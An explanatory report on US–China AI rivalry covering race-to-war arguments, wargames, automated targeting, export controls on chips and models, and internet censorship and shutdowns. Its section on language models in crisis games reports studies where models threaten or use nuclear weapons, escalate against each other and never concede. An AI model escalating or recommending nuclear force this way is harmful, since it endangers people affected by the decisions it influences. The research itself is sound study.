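*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two beliefs used to justify an AI race are also reasons to avoid one. These beliefs are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack first, so the danger of war grows as the leader pulls ahead. Even if the winner kept control of its superintelligence, that much power could undermine democracy at home. The paper concludes that states should cooperate to control the technology.

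The argument works well against someone who holds both beliefs and expects the rival to hold them too, but it is weaker if the rival does not. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI that it is for Silicon Valley. If China's leaders doubt that AGI would be decisive, an American lead might not provoke them. Washington could then hope to win without a war, though it would be relying on China not to change its mind as the technology improved.

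### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams representing the American and Chinese governments and technology companies try to develop "radically transformative AI" while dealing with one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the three lead facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours of play.

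Companies in the game usually sided with their own governments, so the teams split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc often used military force at the end of a race to keep the winner from deploying its AI, much as the theory of preventive attack predicts. But teams also often reached transformative AI at the same time, which fits poorly with the idea that one side would gain a lasting monopoly. Players sometimes used force over Taiwan earlier in the game, though this rarely determined the outcome. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

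Theft of models or algorithms was one of the most common events. Agreements to slow down were possible, but the players found it hard to trust each other and often cheated. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators became more worried about a war over AI and came to think an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy was critical. With such an agreement, they were also more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race.

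These findings come from the facilitators' memories, and the rules put every team in a race from the start. Players also know that nobody will die if they order a strike. The games are therefore better evidence of which problems arise once states are racing than of how likely war is.

### When machines set the pace

An AI race could also lead to war by speeding up decisions to fire. Suppose two navies face each other, and an officer on either side takes ten minutes to approve a shot. If one navy lets its software approve shots in ten seconds, the other could lose its ships while its officers are still deciding. It has to automate too, even if it trusts its software less. Both are then equally fast, but they have lost most of the time a person had to notice a mistake.

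In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compares this danger to a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices that trading programs cause by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. American regulators traced the crash to one fund's program, which was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell even faster.

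A safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. American exchanges now have broader circuit breakers. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

Nobody can halt both sides of a war at once, the way a stock exchange can halt trading, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Each side could program its own weapons to pause, but would worry that the other might keep firing. Leaving time for human judgment has mattered before. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

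There are reasons to doubt that machines alone could start a major war. Mueller finds strong historical evidence that wars begin by choice rather than by accident, and leaders could still choose to stop after a short clash between drones. Fearon adds that armies unsure whether an enemy has hacked their systems may hesitate to begin any complex operation. The danger is greatest if a clash destroys something important, such as a warship or an early-warning satellite, before leaders know what happened, because they would then have to decide what to do under much more pressure.

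### Maven, Minab and Ukraine

The war in Iran has shown how quickly armed forces can already work through a list of targets with AI. Maven's 1,000 targets in 24 hours amount to one every 86 seconds. At that pace, twenty officers working in parallel without a break could spend nearly half an hour on each target, so careful checks are possible, but only with enough people.

One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude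 had in the strike (The Next Web). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts may be compatible. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old error, and a person approving many targets may miss it. Slower planners might have made the same mistake with the same outdated intelligence, though they would have had more time to question it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the strike is evidence that fast targeting can end in disaster, but not that AI caused this disaster.

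Armies in Ukraine are automating their drones mainly because jamming disrupts radio links. As drones stop needing those links, each side has a reason to build better defences, which give the other a reason to make its drones more autonomous. The pressure on Ukraine's rule requiring human confirmation therefore comes from the battlefield as much as from any policy.

The war also provides some evidence against rapid escalation. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But its leaders had time to decide, and the drones destroyed only part of one branch of its nuclear forces. A faster attack on more of those forces would be a much harder test of this restraint.

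### Language models in crisis games

Armed forces may also use language models to write assessments or suggest options in a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states say humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the people who decide. Researchers have tested how models behave in invented crises.

The largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

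In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The average rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models.

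The answers were also inconsistent. All five matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Some disagreement was expected because the researchers used a setting that lets models vary their answers, but an adviser that recommends a nuclear threat only some of the time is hard to rely on. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

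The test's design limits what a government can learn from these numbers. Models had to pick from a short list in a single turn, without asking for information or consulting allies. In a small sample of questions, the researchers let models reject the list, and every answer that rejected it on arms control proposed conditional cooperation. The test had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced several of the ones tested.

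All the questions were in English, which may have affected the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Two governments using the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dangerous situations, many of them built as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together 61 per cent of the time. The rate was 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 57 per cent in the stag hunt and 77 per cent in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent.

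A model can reason well and still score low in the prisoner's dilemma, because that game rewards selfishness. The stag hunt results are more worrying, because in that game both sides do best when both show restraint. Another AI model, GPT-5.1, wrote and screened the scenarios, so they may be tidier than real crises. Changes to the rules, such as adding a mediator, improved the results by up to 31 per cent.

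Models behaved more aggressively when they played against each other over many turns. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as opposing leaders in nuclear crises that lasted more than 300 turns in all. The models readily crossed the nuclear threshold, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew.

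Payne's results differ greatly from those of Jensen and colleagues, whose models almost never used nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that pressure builds as an opponent responds, which can't happen when a model answers a single question. A model that seems cautious in a questionnaire may therefore act differently in a long crisis. But Payne tested only three models, in a simulation where they acted as leaders instead of advising people.

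Two earlier experiments, from 2024, had similar results. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that excluded nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and some built up arms against each other, as in an arms race.

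## Export controls and the struggle over chips and models

Since 2022, the United States and China have each used export controls to withhold things the other needs for AI. An export control works best at a chokepoint, where the buyer has few or no other suppliers. If the buyer can get the same chip or metal elsewhere, a ban mostly hurts the seller.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the main theory of how states use chokepoints. The theory starts from the fact that global networks grow unevenly. A bank that wants to send money abroad joins the messaging system that other banks already use, which makes the system more attractive to the next bank. Most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, many of them in the United States or allied countries.

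A state with power over a hub can watch the traffic through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard see every cell. It can also cut off an adversary, which is the chokepoint effect. One of the paper's two test cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose system carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, under American pressure and a European Union order.

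Farrell and Newman argue that to use a hub, a state needs effective jurisdiction over it and suitable laws and agencies. In the chip industry, the United States gets much of its jurisdiction from rules that extend American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the German engineering company Bosch overlooked one of these rules. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and car software in plants that relied on equipment derived from American technology, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would use them. The goods therefore needed American licences, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a penalty of about $36 million on Bosch.

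Export licensing also gives governments information about foreign buyers, because an exporter normally has to name the buyer and the purpose. A ministry that licenses rare earth exports, for example, learns which foreign factories depend on them.

### Who holds which chokepoint

Four chokepoints matter most for AI:

| Stage | Where | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan | 92% of capacity in 2019 |
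| Making extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% |
| Designing AI chips | United States | 70–95% for Nvidia alone in 2024 |
| Refining rare earths | China | More than 90% in 2026 |

The figures for Taiwan and Nvidia are industry estimates, probably too high by now because TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona and Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, although the design work is still American. The rare-earth figure comes from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

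EUV machines print the finest patterns on a chip. Chinese factories can't buy them, so they make advanced chips on an older type of machine by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips.

The United States has less direct control than the table might suggest, because ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Washington had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking machines with its own.

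China's chokepoint, rare earth refining, is probably easier to replace than EUV lithography. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground and other countries have refined them before, whereas EUV took about two decades to go from a research project to a product. But a new refinery still takes years to build, which is too long for a missile factory that has run out of rare earth magnets.

### The chip controls of 2022 to 2024

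The American controls of October 2022 covered chips and the machines that make them. They applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800 to train its model.

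In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit was a TPP of 4,800. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule also limited TPP per square millimetre, to stop companies from evading the main limit by dividing a powerful chip into small ones.

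Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of controls. The H20 is weak at training models, but it has a lot of fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one.

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. It also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, which means they need a licence to buy many American goods. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons.

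The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through other countries. It exempted close allies from licensing, capped the computing power most other countries could buy, and normally refused licences for exports to China and Russia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw or replace it until November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), this delay meant that data centres serving Chinese AI developers could obtain restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars.

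### Trading one control for another

In 2025 the United States and China began to bargain with their export controls. In April, during a tariff war, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets of electric cars and missiles. In May the United States began requiring licences to export chip-design software to China. It dropped that requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

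A larger exchange followed in the autumn. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule of 30 September extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. In October China added five more rare earths to its controls. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign chips. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and both governments suspended these measures for a year.

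### Chips that China turned away

The United States also began to allow chip sales to China that it had blocked. In August 2025 it approved H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026.

The government's cut raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute forbids fees for export licences. Under the new arrangement, H200 chips made by TSMC in Taiwan entered the United States first, and Nvidia paid a 25 per cent import tariff on them. This may have been a way around both bans.

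Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing then restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

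Beijing was also reserving part of its market for Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. In December, Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese companies.

### The position after Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, though American companies that run data centres there are exempt. Data centres worldwide that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China have 90 days to get a licence. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)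 puts the threshold for certain kinds of access at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H200 chips.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports. The truce now consists of short extensions, and some important controls are outside it:

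- Suspended until 10 January 2027: the American Affiliates Rule, China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 and its controls on 16 American organisations.
- Suspended until 27 January 2027: China's general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that a separate ban on exports to American military users remains.
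- In force: China's licences for the seven rare earths of April 2025, the American controls on the most advanced chips, and the new data-centre rule, whose 90 days end in mid-February.

### From chips to models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to the use of finished AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that on the afternoon of 12 June the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains, so it switched both models off for everyone.

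Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not judge how serious the problem was.

On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that allies lost access too. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order cut it off days later.

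Export law fits closed-model services poorly because customers receive only answers, which don't exist until somebody asks for them. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the AI Diffusion Rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration had abandoned it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because Washington was loosening its chip controls on China while keeping a model from its allies. Anthropic already did not offer its models in China.

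The order still set a precedent. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it turned voluntary testing of new models into licensing in practice, because every developer now knows what the government can do.

A rival can also copy much of what a closed model can do without getting its weights. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

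Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. American developers forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models, but these terms are hard to enforce in China, and probably no one owns the copyright in a model's answers. Critics add that the American companies trained their own models on other people's books and websites, often without asking.

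Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, weakens chip controls because imitating a capability takes less compute than discovering it. It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but a careful copier's account may look much like an ordinary business customer's.

### Whether the controls work

Trade figures are part of the evidence that American controls limit Chinese computing power. According to the Congressional Research Service, American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024. These figures leave out American sales through other countries, so they may overstate the fall.

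The fivefold American lead in AI computing power is weaker evidence, because American companies might have spent more on data centres even without controls.

The behaviour of Chinese buyers is more convincing evidence that Chinese suppliers could not yet provide enough good chips. The buyers rented chips in Malaysia and Thailand, and bought billions of dollars' worth of H200s when the US and Chinese governments let them. China also reportedly asked the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

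There is also evidence that the controls speed up China's shift to domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that they had cut the company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. He wanted the controls loosened, so he had a reason to stress the damage, but Beijing's later decision to hold back Nvidia's H200 chips suggests he was right about the direction of the effect. However, China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, though the controls may have made the plan more urgent.

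Chinese production has also replaced imported chips less completely than it appears. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, but Huawei used other design companies as intermediaries to get TSMC to make some of them.

Leaks like this make the controls hard to evaluate, since a control may fail because it was a bad idea or because it was badly enforced. Before the Affiliates Rule, a listed company's subsidiaries could often buy technology that the parent could not. Huawei also sold its phone brand Honor to a government-backed consortium in 2020 and reportedly transferred some research teams with it. The United States never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology. Companies outside China found gaps too. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip machinery, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments through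 South Korea.

Both sides of the American debate can cite the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as support. Supporters of strict controls can argue that Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington does, so selling them only fills a gap until Chinese chips are ready. Opponents can argue that Beijing learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, so Washington lost a customer it could have kept dependent. Chinese officials see the controls as economic coercion and self-reliance as a sensible defence against it.

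The chips in Hong Kong show that Chinese companies still want American chips, since otherwise the government would not need to hold them back. The chips can't show what Beijing would have done without the controls, but it seems willing to accept less computing power now in return for more independence later.

A rough calculation suggests that export controls can greatly reduce China's computing power and still delay its best models by less than a year. The small gap between American and Chinese models therefore doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though it is often taken as proof. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that rate, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute would be only 12 to 14 months behind. Chinese models have actually been about seven months behind on average, possibly because of distillation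 and more efficient training. The shortage of compute may do more to limit how many people and companies can use AI at the same time.

China's mineral controls look more successful if their aim is to win concessions. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives, and China has gained such an advantage. The United States dropped its restrictions on chip-design software within about two months and suspended the Affiliates Rule within about six weeks. But using this leverage also weakens it, because each threat gives American industry another reason to pay for refineries outside China.

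### Whether this is an arms race

Some of these exchanges look like Richardson's model of an arms race. China answered the American controls of December 2024 in one day and the Affiliates Rule in less than two weeks.

Other moves don't fit Richardson's equations, in which restraint by one side reduces the pressure on the other to arm. When the United States eased its controls by allowing H200 sales, China restricted imports. Beijing was apparently reacting to its dependence on American chips, which the sales would have increased.

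Domestic politics also drove several American decisions. Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200. After a dispute within the administration over how strict to be with China, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the data-centre rule of November 2026, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules. The order to Anthropic responded to a reported flaw in a model's safeguards, and no Chinese move is known to have prompted it.

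Export controls are also much easier to reverse than a military build-up. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that on 9 November both governments extended their suspensions to the same date. The controls resemble bargaining more than an arms race, because a government can suspend them for two months while it negotiates, which it can't do with a fleet of warships.

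The race for self-reliance comes closer to an arms race. A Chinese chip factory makes American controls less effective, and an American refinery does the same to China's. Such projects take away a means of pressure that the other side was counting on, even though each side can present its own as purely defensive. The truce suspends some export controls but does not stop either government from paying for more factories and refineries.

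## What it means for the internet to fragment

The United States and China restrict each other's access to chips and minerals. Many governments also filter foreign websites, ban foreign apps or disconnect their own citizens during unrest, and journalists tend to call all three practices internet fragmentation. Specialists disagree about whether such measures break up the network or only limit what people can do on it. Whether the internet fragmented long ago or has not fragmented at all depends on the definition used.

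### Three definitions

Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum, sort 28 examples into three kinds:

- Technical fragmentation (12 examples) covers faults and changes in the infrastructure that keep systems from fully exchanging packets, or make the internet behave differently in different places. A rival root, with its own master list of names, would be a severe case.
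- Governmental fragmentation (10 examples) covers state policies and actions that "constrain or prevent certain uses of the Internet" to make, share or reach information.
- Commercial fragmentation (6 examples) covers business practices that have the same effect. One example is a walled garden, a service that keeps users and their data inside one company's system.

The paper divides the internet into five layers: physical links, the packets that cross them, the rules for transporting data, applications, and the content and transactions on top. Technical fragmentation affects the lower four layers and is fragmentation "of" the internet. Governments and companies usually target the top layer, causing fragmentation "on" the internet. The two overlap when a government tampers with addresses to hide an article it objects to.

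Drake and his co-authors also classify each case of fragmentation by whether it already exists, whether anyone intended it, how deep it goes, and whether it is good or bad. Unlike a company that chooses to separate itself from strangers with a firewall, a censor separates people who never agreed to it. The paper quotes the economist Eli Noam, who even welcomes a future of several internets, with cloud companies translating between them.

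Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, defines fragmentation much more narrowly. In a speech restating his 2017 book *Will the Internet Fragment?*, Mueller (2020) argues that the Internet Protocol (IP), the common format for addressing and carrying packets, joins tens of thousands of networks into one. By his definition, the internet would fragment only if the world split between incompatible protocols at that level. He sees no sign of this, since operators can barely manage to upgrade IP to a version with more addresses.

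Mueller uses the term "alignment" for states' attempts to make authority over the network match their borders. He expects these attempts to fail because a state must choose between sovereignty over its network and a global connection. A state that insisted on sovereignty would become a "digital island", which he thinks not even China or Russia wants.

In *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, Hill recommends the book but calls it a tract for a utopian form of governance. Mueller's definition also has a more practical weakness. If a country kept using IP at home but cut every cable to the outside world, its network would pass the test because it would still be compatible with everyone else's, even though nobody abroad could reach it.

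The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting of governments, companies, engineers and campaigners, set up a network of volunteers to find common ground. Their framework, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation*, has three categories:

- Technical infrastructure: threats to the ability of networks to carry data to one another worldwide.
- Governance and coordination: standards bodies that duplicate each other's work or shut people out, and governments whose rules conflict with jointly agreed ones.
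- User experience: people who try to do the same thing online get different content, options or interfaces.

User experience is a broad category that includes differences most people welcome, such as search results in the reader's own language. The framework therefore treats a difference as harmful only if somebody forces it on users or if it hampers communication and access. The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation Output report* (2025) adds an equality principle, under which everyone should start with the same access to whatever a publisher meant to make public.

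### The Great Firewall

China filters foreign traffic mainly where it enters and leaves the country. Batke and Edelson explain in *Network-Level Censorship* that five state-owned companies run all the international gateways. In 2018, two of them controlled more than 90 per cent of the paths in and out, so the government has few places to watch.

Suppose a reader in Shanghai tries to open a banned American news site. The attempt can fail at three points:

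- Names. The request for the site's numerical address crosses the border. A device there copies the request, recognises the banned name and sends back a false address. The forged answer has a shorter distance to travel, so it arrives first, and the server in Shanghai ignores the real one.
- Addresses. If the reader already has the right address, routers near the border may hold false information that no route to it exists. They then throw the packets away. A 2019 study found this kind of block on nearly 40,000 of the world's million most popular sites.
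- Packets. If the packets do get out, another device searches copies of them for the site's name, which is readable even at the start of most encrypted connections. When it finds a banned name, it sends both computers forged packets that end the connection, as if each had hung up on the other.

Inspecting copies takes far less computing power than holding up every packet at the border, so ordinary trade can continue at a tolerable speed.

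The Great Firewall's filters use different blocklists. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) tested more than a billion domain names over 20 months and found that the filter for unencrypted web traffic blocked 943,000 domains, while the filter for encrypted traffic blocked only 55,000. These gaps can help users reach blocked sites. The website of the privacy tool I2P was on the lists for domain name lookups and unencrypted traffic only, so a user who had stored its correct IP address could still open it over an encrypted connection.

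The system has also become more precise. It used to block any domain name that contained "torproject.org", the address of a well-known anonymity tool, so it also blocked mentorproject.org. The censors have since corrected such careless rules, which had blocked more than 41,000 harmless sites.

Traffic that stays inside China may now pass through a provincial firewall, even though it doesn't pass through the national one. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025) found that Henan province filters traffic leaving the province, including traffic to other parts of China. Over the months of testing, Henan's filter blocked 4.2 million domains, more than five times as many as the national firewall, partly because it blocked whole groups of addresses, such as all those ending in ".com.au". The researchers found no similar filtering in the six other places they tested.

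China could probably keep its domestic internet running if it cut itself off from the rest of the world. An Oracle analysis, reported by CircleID (2019), reached this conclusion because no foreign telephone companies operated inside the country, and Chinese companies already provide the search, payment and messaging services that most people use. A brief incident in 2025 suggests how quickly a cut could happen. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) reports that forged packets broke every cross-border connection on port 443, which encrypted websites use, for about 74 minutes in the middle of the night. The equipment did not match any known part of the firewall, so this may have been a test of a new device or a mistake with an old one. A lasting cut would badly hurt exporters, banks and researchers.

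### Russia's sovereign internet

Russia had to impose control on a network with thousands of private providers. Each used to carry out blocking orders with its own equipment, so a banned site might open with one company and not with another. The "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, gave the state a hand in all three parts of the system:

- Packets. Providers must install boxes that inspect traffic and that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls remotely. It can now slow or block a service across the country without waiting for each company to act.
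- Names. Providers must use a national name system, which normally gives the same answers as the global one but which the state can change. In February 2026 Roskomnadzor reportedly removed WhatsApp's entry, so that phones looking for the service no longer received an address.
- Routes. Providers must report their cross-border lines, and in an emergency the regulator may direct where traffic goes.

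Russia's filtering boxes were inaccurate at first. When Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter in March 2021, it targeted domain names containing "t.co", Twitter's short address for links, and also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com, which contain the same letters. The boxes have since become a routine tool. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022, Signal in 2024 and WhatsApp in 2026.

Since May 2025 the authorities have also repeatedly switched off mobile internet in many regions, usually saying that Ukrainian drones use mobile networks to navigate. In October 2026 the digital ministry warned of three days of restrictions in central Moscow to protect international summits, according to CNews' *В центре Москвы начались проблемы с мобильным интернетом. Они продлятся три дня* (2026).

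During these shutdowns, phones can reach only a "white list" of approved services, including the search company Yandex, the shopping site Ozon and the government's own portal. Unlike ordinary censorship, which blocks only listed sites, a white list blocks everything not on it, including most Russian websites. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Maksut Shadayev, said in November that the list had passed 900 services and was near the limit of what operators' equipment could handle. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes a campaign against white-listed sites that carried forbidden content, such as advertisements for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user's traffic is going.

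Russia's internet is less certain than China's to keep working if cut off from the rest of the world. In December 2024, Roskomnadzor blocked access to foreign sites in parts of the North Caucasus for about a day as an exercise, and domestic services kept working. Russia has its own search engine, social networks and payment system. But it has far more internet providers and cross-border connections than China. Many Russian sites also depend on foreign software and security certificates that would stop working at different times, so a one-day regional exercise reveals few of those failures.

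### Iran's shutdowns

Iran can cut itself off from the global internet more easily than Russia can because nearly all its foreign traffic passes through gateways that two state bodies control. It has also spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, which connects Iranian banks, government offices and websites without using foreign servers.

Iran's gateways can stop announcing routes to Iranian addresses, which leaves networks abroad with no path to them, or they can keep announcing the routes but discard the packets that arrive. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran used both methods, and connectivity fell to about 5 per cent of normal for most of a week, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. Many domestic services kept working. During the war with Israel in June 2025, most routes remained in place while the traffic over them collapsed. In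 January 2026, faced with nationwide protests, the government again cut off nearly the whole country, this time for weeks.

These episodes are the best evidence that a country of about 90 million people can survive without the global internet for a while. They are also evidence that disconnecting does damage, since Iran restored at least part of the connection each time before the government's quarrel with its opponents was over. Some Iranians stayed online through smuggled satellite terminals, which the government can't cut off at the gateways.

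### A blocked reader, a paywall and a banned app

Website owners can also block visitors by location. When the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers instead of complying. Such a website looks up each visitor's IP address in a location database and shows Europeans a notice instead of the article. By one count, more than 1,000 American news sites were doing the same two months later. Mueller considers such cases uncommon, because most large American companies found it easier to comply and other countries copied the law. Some government websites also block foreign visitors. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) studies this kind of geo-blocking by the Chinese state.

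A paywall uses none of this machinery. The packets arrive and the site answers, but it asks for money before it shows the article.

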